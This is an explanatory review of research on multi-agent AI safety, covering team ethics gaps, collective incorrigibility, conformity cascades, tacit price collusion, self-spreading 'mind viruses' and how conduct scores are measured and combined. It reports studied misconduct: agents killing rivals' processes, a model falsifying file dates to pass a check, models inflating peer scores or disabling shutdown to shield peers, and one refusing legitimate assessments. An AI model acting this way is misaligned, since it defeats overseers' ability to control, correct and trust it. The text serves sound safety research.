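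Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by specialists, fellow coders or the project manager did not reliably close the gap in either task. Telling reviewers to test the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either, nor did making every coder personally responsible for that safety. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one coder the authority to change any file to meet them. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task. It also helped most models in the news task, but teams running Opus 4.6 remained eight points below that level.

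This result also complicates the idea that each agent followed its specification. An agent that stays within its assigned task is usually doing what its developers want, and one that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can cause harm. Every agent's conduct may therefore be reasonably defensible. The safety lead made a difference because checking the whole program was now part of an assigned role.

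### A safer model or a safer team

Better models might solve the problem without any change to the team. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams became much smaller in most tasks. A team's average score can rise because the new model behaves better everywhere, which raises the scores of single agents and teams equally and leaves the gap unchanged, or because it behaves better specifically in teams, which closes the gap.

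To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a regression with three terms:

ethics score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × new model + β₃ × team × new model.

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new model" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₁ is the gap between teams and single agents with the old model, β₂ is the improvement for a single agent with the new model, and β₃ is any further improvement that only teams receive. The gap with the new model is therefore β₁ + β₃.

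| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Gain for single agents (β₂) | Extra gain for teams (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

The new model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task it improved both by the same amount, so the gap did not shrink. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the largest improvement in the news task.

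The two successes need some qualification. Single Opus 4.5 agents scored close to 1.0 in the sepsis task, only 0.024 above their predecessors. Single agents had so little room to improve that almost any improvement had to appear in the teams, whether or not the new model was better at teamwork. The teams' business advantage also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. Some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, particularly for opening a car plant and for an election campaign.

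Results for other developers' models further weaken any general claim. Shen and colleagues found large ethics gaps between single agents and teams for Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics when working alone, so its teams could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its teams less effective than a single agent. Because OpenAI does not train its models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them with a rubric based on OpenAI's own published specification. Under that rubric, teams did worse than single agents in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario.

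The team's organisation mattered less than the model. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that structure had only small effects on ethics scores. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger effect.

The researchers claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its specification when working alone but not when working in a team. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, reported the effect "across all settings" in its abstract. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that other designs might make teams safer than single agents, and that enforcement cases are an imperfect guide to what is wrong. Even the narrow claim is enough to refute the argument that a team of well-behaved agents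 must behave well.

Newer models have not consistently narrowed the gap between teams and single agents. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams running Mythos Preview scored 59 points lower than single agents in the sepsis task, the largest gap of any model, but only 3 points lower in the news task, the smallest. Opus 4.6 teams were 35 points behind in the sepsis task, where Opus 4.5 had almost closed the gap in the earlier study. The change of model may not fully explain this difference, because the basic teams in the later study had no peer review. Opus 4.1 teams were only about 5 points behind in the later study, compared with roughly 15 in the earlier one. The gap for one task and team design is evidently a poor guide to the gap for another.

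### Agents that accept correction

In these experiments, the agents shared a goal and failed mostly because nobody attended to the task as a whole. Agents can also fail as a group when each one fully understands the situation. The theoretical evidence for this concerns *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

The standard model is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses sensibly, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. This gives an uncertain agent a reason to wait. That reason is weaker if the human makes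 mistakes or the agent is already confident.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study the off-switch game with several agents. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are switched off. In their simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

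| This system's choice | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, each system gets 5 for waiting for permission and 4 for acting without it, so each is corrigible on its own. If both are on and both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if one expects the other to act, it gets 3 for acting and only 2 for waiting. Both acting without permission is therefore also a stable outcome, although each would do better if both waited. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is the best choice in every stable outcome, so this pair is not corrigible. The definition is strict, since the two systems might well settle on waiting.

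The failure is less surprising because the countries are rivals. The example also lies outside the paper's formal model, in which two agents serve one human and all three receive the same payoff. The human knows the true value of each action but sometimes chooses badly. The agents may disagree about those values, though each knows what the other believes. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

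Corrigibility can break down even when each agent would defer to a human if it acted alone. Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and each believes that its own campaign would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. Alone, each would ask the marketing manager before launching, because waiting is worth 0.49, slightly more than the 0.48 it expects from launching. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. If the second agent launches without asking, the first expects a loss of 0.10 if it launches too, since its campaign would take money from one it distrusts. If it waits, it expects a loss of 0.18, because the manager might run only the other campaign. The only stable outcome is that both launch without permission.

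Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents are corrigible as a group, however many there are, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agents then contribute the same value whether a given agent acts or waits, so their contribution cannot affect its choice. This condition resembles Wimsatt's "no interaction" test for properties that add up.

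They call the positive result "knife-edge" because small departures from a simple sum can break it. In one of their examples, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. On its own, an agent that expects 0.4 would wait. If acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, the value of its action rises to 0.55 once the other agent acts, and it no longer waits. An agent that expected 0.2 would still wait, because the bonus raises the value only to 0.35. Small interactions therefore mainly affect agents that were already barely corrigible, like those in the advertising example.

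The proofs show that collective incorrigibility is possible, but not how often it would occur among language-model agents. Real agents can usually exchange messages, which might help them agree to wait or let them mislead one another. The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) lets each of two agents ask a human for supervision, and examines what they must believe about the human to do so. The assumption that the human knows the true value of every action is generous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption for a single agent, and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off. An overseer who knows less than the agents may therefore be unable to rely on even one of them to be corrigible.

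## When agents copy one another or make the same choice

Suppose a bank runs 50 lending agents, and one morning they all start refusing applicants from the same district. One agent may have refused first, and the others may have followed after seeing its decisions. This is *influence*, where agents change what they do because of other agents. Alternatively, all 50 may run the same model, which wrongly treats the district as a sign of risk. Agents that make the same choice because they were alike from the start have a *shared disposition*, and they need not observe one another.

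An observer who sees only the 50 refusals can't tell whether the agents copied one another or share a prejudice, but the remedies differ. Hiding the agents' decisions from one another would stop the copying but wouldn't correct a shared prejudice. Testing one agent alone would probably reveal the prejudice if the test included applicants from that district, but it wouldn't show whether the agent tends to copy others, because there would be no other agents to copy.

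### A majority that sustains itself

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how agents influence one another. They ran several copies of one model, usually 50, and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's opinion, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory of their earlier answers.

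The researchers tracked the group with a single number, the collective opinion:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

N_A and N_B are the numbers of agents supporting opinions A and B. An evenly split group has m = 0, and a unanimous one has m = 1 or m = −1. If 5 of 50 agents support A and 45 support B, m is −0.8.

The chance that the next agent will choose A, written P(m), rose with m along the same S-shaped curve for almost every model and pair of opinions:

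P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1, so P rises from 0 to 1. Here h is the model's bias, which is positive if the model favours A, and β is the strength of its conformity. An agent with β = 0 answers at random, while one with a large β and little bias nearly always sides with the majority.

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. Since 10% of the group supports A, agents leave A faster than they join it, and the group settles with roughly 96% of its members supporting B, even though the agents are biased towards A. With a stronger bias, h = 0.4, an agent in the same position would choose A 17% of the time. That is more than 10%, so support for A grows until almost everyone supports it.

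De Marzo and colleagues borrowed the formula for the boundary between these cases from the physics of magnets. A group can get stuck on the opinion it leans against only if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, which lies between the two values of h in the example.

The researchers fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as tea and coffee. Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification". When a large enough majority started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with it, and when 45 of 50 agents started with it, virtually all runs did. In other cases, the starting majority did not change the outcome. Gemma groups returned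 to renewable energy even when most agents started with fossil fuels, and groups running Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B always moved to gender self-identification.

The researchers estimated from the fitted values that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B in this way, about 60% could trap Gemini and about 30% ChatGPT. They then tested 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with about 95% of agents opposed to the model's bias. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed opposed to the bias from those that recovered. In further tests with 20 to 500 agents, bias tended to weaken as groups grew while conformity held steady or rose slightly, so large groups are probably at least as easy to trap as small ones. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but could change whether a particular pair of opinions could trap a group.

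An attacker could exploit these traps. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion. On energy, it returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had been added. For some opinions, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion permanently. Removing the stubborn agents might therefore not restore a group's original opinion. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that an established belief was harder to dislodge than to prevent.

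### How far the opinion experiments reach

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on a view it would not have reached from an even split. By this definition, a group of tea lovers that ends up supporting coffee is misaligned, and so is a group that moves to a better view through conformity. The experiments show that a group can depart from its members' leanings, but this departure is an ethical failure only if those leanings were worth keeping.

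The agents also had little to rely on besides the list of opinions, because they did little or no reasoning before answering and most of the questions had no factual answer. Conformity may be weaker when agents have something else to rely on. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models that could reliably solve a set of tasks conformed to a wrong group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's classic experiments of the 1950s. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. But agents can still go wrong on factual questions. In simulations reported in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), for four of the eight models, populations of agents confidently adopted false claims.

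It is unclear whether better models will conform less. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which the larger models were more independent. The S-shaped curve may not be the best description. According to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), no earlier study had compared rival formulas across several language models under the same conditions.

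A tester who asked one Gemma agent for its view, without showing it other opinions, would learn at most which way it leans. That would predict the group's choice from an even start, but not from a start with 45 agents on the other side. The curve P(m) also describes a single agent, but it predicted the groups well. Testing one agent can therefore be enough if the tester shows it the opinions it might meet, and knows who will hear whom and how the group's opinions will be split at the start.

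### Coordination and group size

Agents can influence a group without seeing all of it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each player chose one of two words, and both players gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds and tried to maximise their own points, but nobody told them that they belonged to a larger population. The population still settled on one word in nearly every case.

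Both words work equally well, so we might expect unbiased agents to settle on each about half the time. Flint and colleagues tested this in populations of 24 agents, using 11 pairs of words and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). To make 1,000 runs of each practical, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated the games from those records. The simulations closely matched games between live models.

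Coordination changed the agents' initial bias in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", it amplified an existing preference for "Mexican". With "White" and "African", populations of initially neutral agents came to favour "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents that initially leaned towards "straight" mostly settled on "gay". Coordination can reverse a bias in this way because every choice after an agent's first also depends on its memory. For instance, a model might open with "straight" slightly more often but switch to "gay" more readily after a mismatch.

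Population size also mattered. Llama's reversal appeared only with six or more agents. Larger populations generally settled on the favoured word more often, until the outcome became certain. The outcome was certain with just two agents for one pair of words in Llama, but required about 10,000 for another pair in QwQ-32B. A few early coincidences can fill most agents' memories with either word in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one. Size has less effect in some other settings. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity of 55% to 65% in groups of 10 to 40 GPT-4o mini agents, though the dissenters were instructed to fit in.

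Testing one agent's opening choice would have predicted an even split between "White" and "African" and the wrong winner between "straight" and "gay". A trial with four or five Llama agents would also have missed the reversal. The researchers could predict the outcome from records of how each model responds to every memory, but only by simulating thousands of meetings. Neither word is a wrong answer in this game, so the study is better evidence that group outcomes are hard to predict than that they are harmful.

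### Telling bias from conformity

When agents agree, their log of answers can help to show whether they influenced one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on a square grid. One agent at a time saw whether its four neighbours stood at "yes" or "no" and chose a state for itself. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the neighbours' total, k, is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. De Nobili counted how often agents chose yes at each value of k and fitted the equation

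log-odds of yes = 2(h + Jk).

Here h is bias, which affects an agent's answer whatever its neighbours do, and J is the influence of each neighbour. If J is zero, the agents ignore one another. De Nobili also ran the experiment with the two words swapped, to check whether the agents preferred the word "yes" itself.

For Llama 3.1 8B, at the least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. If all four neighbours choose no, the log-odds of an agent choosing yes are 2 × (2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, a 94% chance. Yet of the three models tested, this was the one most influenced by its neighbours. For Phi-4 mini, J was close to zero. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference", and argues that agreement among many such agents is no better evidence than asking one agent many times.

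A test of one isolated agent would have predicted the group's answer here, because an agent's neighbours had little influence on its choice. Llama 3.1 8B also had one of the weaker tendencies to conform in the opinion experiments, so the two findings conflict less than they may seem to. The three models were small, and the question was only a choice between two words. De Nobili also notes that changing the prompt can dramatically alter the balance between bias and conformity. An observer would therefore need to repeat the measurement for each model and task.

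### Thirty agents with one idea

Larger models also make the same choices without any sign of copying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of its Claude models. In one, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title without any guidance on what to write about. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players gain by cooperating but are tempted to cheat, agents adopted the same strategy and all cheated at the same moment.

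A tester who ran one agent alone several times would probably have seen the branch name. The name is sensible and causes difficulty only because so many agents choose it, so the tester would have had no reason to object to it.

The same tendency does more damage when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. A single agent on an idle system would probably have got its jobs through, and its persistence might have looked like a strength.

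Similar agents can also come into conflict, which testing one agent alone would not reveal. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the task of translating the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about the others. All the models it tested quickly assumed that someone was sabotaging their work, and responded by disabling accounts and killing the others' processes. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

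Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude. But it still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. De Marzo and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared the biases of their nine models across topics and found that most pairs leaned the same way, with the closest agreement within model families. Mixing models from several companies would probably make a group more varied without making its members independent.

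### Matching prices without an agreement

When agents set prices, they can both influence one another and share a disposition to make the same choice. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate privately, from tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high using only public information. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where all had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

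The board allowed the agents to influence one another, but their similarity may have helped them to draw the same conclusion from what they read. This can happen without anyone suggesting collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments with two prompts that did not tell agents to coordinate but still led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that emphasised long-run profit led to higher prices than the one that pointed out that lower prices sell more. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some agents keep prices high even when the goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer, conditions in which simpler pricing algorithms usually compete on price.

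Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers would disrupt tacit collusion. Their agents ran DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to maximise it over a short period. A seller that undercuts its rival gains immediately but loses later, when the rival cuts its own price, so a seller that ignores the future has no reason to keep its price high.

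| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
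| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion did not take hold among five sellers, but Anthropic saw price matching in markets of three to eight sellers, so the number needed to prevent collusion probably depends on the model and the market.

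An agent tested alone has no rival to match. When Keppo and colleagues tested whether their agents could find the best price for a monopolist, the agents came within 5% of it. A developer would conclude from this result that the agents were competent, but would learn nothing about how two of them would behave together.

### Ideas that spread by themselves

Influence would be most dangerous if a harmful idea could lead the agents that adopt it to spread it further. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create such ideas. They had a language model rewrite messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. In one setting, an agent carrying one of these ideas joined five others on a coding project and could only send them messages. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI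 over people.

The harmful ideas generally spread less well. AI supremacy took hold in teams running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not in teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The Gemini teams that adopted it rarely did anything seriously harmful, although they often wrote files to preserve the idea and discussed "purging" agents that resisted.

In another setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation afterwards, so the idea could persist only in their files. If an agent infects each agent it meets with probability p, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured p for messages that called for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files. Agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions infected 55% of those they met, so the idea would spread if each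 met two others. Agents that had stored it elsewhere infected only 17% and would each need to meet six. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these messages as Claude Haiku 4.5, so its resistance to the idea of AI supremacy did not extend to them.

A short paragraph in an agent's instructions, warning it about self-spreading ideas, prevented nearly all infections. It still worked when the researchers evolved new messages against it, and agents with the warning sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where messages alone failed to spread an idea successfully. They found no sign of very successful spread on the real network either. They conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited" threat. However, they optimised their messages for only two models, and they warn that a large outbreak would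 be hard to end, because somebody would have to reset most of the infected agents at once.

Ordinary false reports are harder to guard against than messages containing an instruction to pass them on, which are fairly easy to recognise, and general suspicion has drawbacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. More suspicion would have helped in that test. In another, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Mythos 5 groups did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. To choose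 correctly, members needed to speak up against an apparent consensus, and the rest needed to believe them.

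## Scoring each agent's conduct and combining the scores

The simplest way to monitor a large group of agents is to score each agent's conduct and combine the scores into one number that an operator can watch. But a score may measure something other than the agent's ethics, and even accurate scores can combine into a misleading number.

### Grades, violation counts and self-reports

The bank could score the ethics of one of its lending agents by having a language model grade the agent's letters to applicants, by counting the rules the agent broke, or by asking the agent about its own conduct.

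A grader compares each letter with a rubric, a list of criteria such as honesty and respect for privacy. The grade is the grader's judgement of how well the letter fits those criteria, and features unrelated to ethics can sway it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists an answer's position in a comparison, its length, its style, and whether it comes from a model related to the grader. The last of these matters if a company uses the same model to write and grade the letters. Some of these biases may be weaker when the grader is judging safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that length had little effect on such judgements, although the order of the answers still mattered.

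Graders may also reward cautious wording, even in a letter that expresses concern for an applicant's finances while steering them towards a ruinous loan. Shen and colleagues used human raters to check for this. Graders also cannot judge some statements from the letter alone. "You will probably be approved" is helpful to most applicants, but it is a lie if the agent has already decided to refuse the applicant.

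Counting violations requires less judgement, because a program can check a log against written rules. But the program can find only what the rules describe. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro could transfer only files that met certain criteria. It copied a file that did not qualify and changed the date so that it would qualify. A program that checked only the dates would have found no violation. A count also rises with the amount of work an agent does. An agent with ten violations in 1,000 applications looks worse than one with two violations in ten applications, although the second agent breaks rules 20 times as often.

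A self-report measures how an agent describes its conduct, which may have little to do with what it did. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 models explained their choices in moral dilemmas. Regardless of model size or prompt, nearly all the explanations used the language of the two highest stages of moral development, which appeal to general principles. Most people do not reason this way. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. If an agent gives equally principled explanations for good and bad decisions, the bank cannot use those explanations to tell which decisions were good.

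### Ratings by other agents

An agent's colleagues may know more about its work than an outside grader does, so the bank could ask them to rate it. But Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that such ratings can be unreliable when a peer's survival depends on them. They gave models tasks such as assessing another model's work, in scenarios where an honest assessment would lead to the other model's shutdown. All the models tested sometimes protected the other model without being told to, for instance by inflating its scores or disabling the shutdown process. The models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, but did more for those that had cooperated.

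Researchers who repeated part of the work in *Peer preservation in LLMs* confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. They also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the employee and an AI peer. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be a special loyalty among AI systems. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know what causes it.

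The bank's ratings may become less accurate once they have consequences. If the feedback layer shuts down agents with low ratings, agents may rate their colleagues too generously, especially those they have worked well with. The bank could avoid telling the raters what happens to low scorers, but they might figure it out.

One model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, often objected openly. It refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The model was obstructing a legitimate assessment, although many safety tests would count a refusal as good conduct. The replication recorded refusals in a separate category. That is better than giving them full marks or none, because whether a refusal is right depends on the request.

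### Agents that recognise a test

All these scores depend on an agent behaving the same way whether or not somebody is measuring its conduct. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote they were probably being tested also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It warns that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. An agent may do the first without the others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, but this does not show that the difference affected the models' answers.

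Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether the framing of a request changes behaviour by giving 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions or none. Without an introduction, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 points in one model.

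The experiment shows that an ethics score depends on how the tester introduces the task, and real requests to a lending agent usually come with no statement about whether they are real. The researchers go further and conclude that test scores overstate how safely a model behaves in real use, but the models behaved slightly better when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader.

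The results also depended on the grader. When responses were scored by a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, compliance fell only from 17.9% to 17.4% when the prompt mentioned a grader. The much larger fall described above came from a language model scoring the same kind of responses. Across all models and introductions, the program detected one significant effect out of 140 and the language model detected 21.

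It is also hard to measure how well a model recognises a test. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model would rate a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. But some models were reacting to the format. When the researchers separated format from purpose, two of the better detectors fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Such a model might behave differently in a multiple-choice exam but fail to notice a test that looks like ordinary bank business.

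### Good answers and good judgement

An agent might give good answers on a test without being able to judge a new case well. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues call giving acceptable answers moral performance, and being able to give them for the right reasons moral competence. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the article's authors works, gives decisions about organ transplants as an example of why the difference between performance and competence matters.

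*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. First, a moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Second, a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so good answers given at different times may come from different standpoints.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare a model that predicts people's moral verdicts to one that predicts their answers to arithmetic questions. The arithmetic model would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so predicting people's answers would not make it good at arithmetic. The researchers therefore scored five skills, including finding the morally relevant facts, weighing them and noticing what information is missing.

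In the first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills, even though the researchers had selected the best human answer to each scenario. GPT-4o was strongest at finding the relevant facts. On that skill, a rater had an estimated 58% chance of preferring its answer to the human one.

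The scenarios in that experiment consisted mostly of morally relevant facts, and they might have been in the models' training data. A second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a loan file looks more like the second kind of scenario, since it might contain one sentence about a recent bereavement among 40 pages of bank statements.

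*Position* (2026) similarly criticizes the tests themselves, because most compare a model's broad values with those of people and few check whether it can apply a moral principle to a particular case. A model could value honesty as much as the average person does and still fail to see that leaving a fee out of a letter is dishonest.

Tests of moral reasoning have not settled how well models reason. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark for the reasoning behind moral answers and argues that current models remain limited. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller models do well when the questions are better at drawing it out. If so, a low score may partly reflect how the questions were asked.

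This debate matters when the bank uses last month's score to decide how much freedom to give an agent next month. The score is then a prediction about cases the agent has not yet seen, and an agent that merely imitates good judgement is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar case. If the bank only wanted a record of past conduct, it could ignore the debate, because leaking a customer's file is a breach whatever the agent's reasoning.

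### Five measures and two systems

Now suppose the scores are accurate and the bank only has to combine them. It is choosing between two systems, each with five agents. A grader has given each agent a misconduct score from 0 (faultless) to 10. The table shows what each agent did, followed by several ways to summarise the group.

| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 lies (score 2) | Nothing wrong (score 0) | |
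| Agent 2 | 2 lies (score 2) | Nothing wrong (score 0) | |
| Agent 3 | 2 lies (score 2) | 1 lie (score 1) | |
| Agent 4 | 2 lies (score 2) | 1 lie (score 1) | |
| Agent 5 | 2 lies (score 2) | 2 privacy breaches (score 9) | |
| Mean score | 2.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Maximum score | 2 | 9 | A |
| Median score | 2 | 1 | B |
| Number of violations | 10 | 4 | B |
| Harm, if a breach equals 5 lies | 10 | 12 | A |
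| Harm, if a breach equals 3 lies | 10 | 8 | B |

The mean and the median rank the systems in opposite orders, although both describe a typical agent. System B's typical agent is better than system A's, but its fifth agent is bad enough to raise its mean above system A's. The bank could also lower system B's mean to 1.1 by adding five idle agents with scores of 0. System B would then appear much better than system A, although its customers would have suffered the same harm.

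Adding idle agents does not lower the maximum score. But the maximum depends on a single score, so one grading error can change it. It also tends to rise with group size. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of a serious breach, a group of five has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. A bank that compared maximum scores would nearly always prefer small groups.

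The median belongs to a family of measures called quantiles. Another is the 90th percentile, the score that about 90% of agents do not exceed. A bank that used it instead of the median would notice system B's fifth agent, because in a group of five the 90th percentile is close to the maximum. But in a group of 100, nine agents could leak files every day without affecting the 90th percentile.

Counting violations gives every violation the same weight, however serious it is. The count also depends on how separate acts are defined in the rulebook. For example, an agent that sends one email containing 400 customers' records has committed one breach if each email counts as an act, or 400 if each record does.

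### How many lies equal a breach

The harm-weighted sum is the only measure in the table that has an explicit weight for how bad each kind of violation is. If a lie counts as 1 and a breach as w, system A scores 10 and system B scores 2 + 2w, so system B is better when w is below 4 and worse when it is above 4.

The bank can't determine from its logs whether the right weight is above or below 4, because that depends partly on a value judgement. It could find out how much money customers lost because of the lies and how many of the leaked records reached criminals. But somebody would still have to decide how much lost money is as bad as a stranger reading a person's medical history, and reasonable people would disagree.

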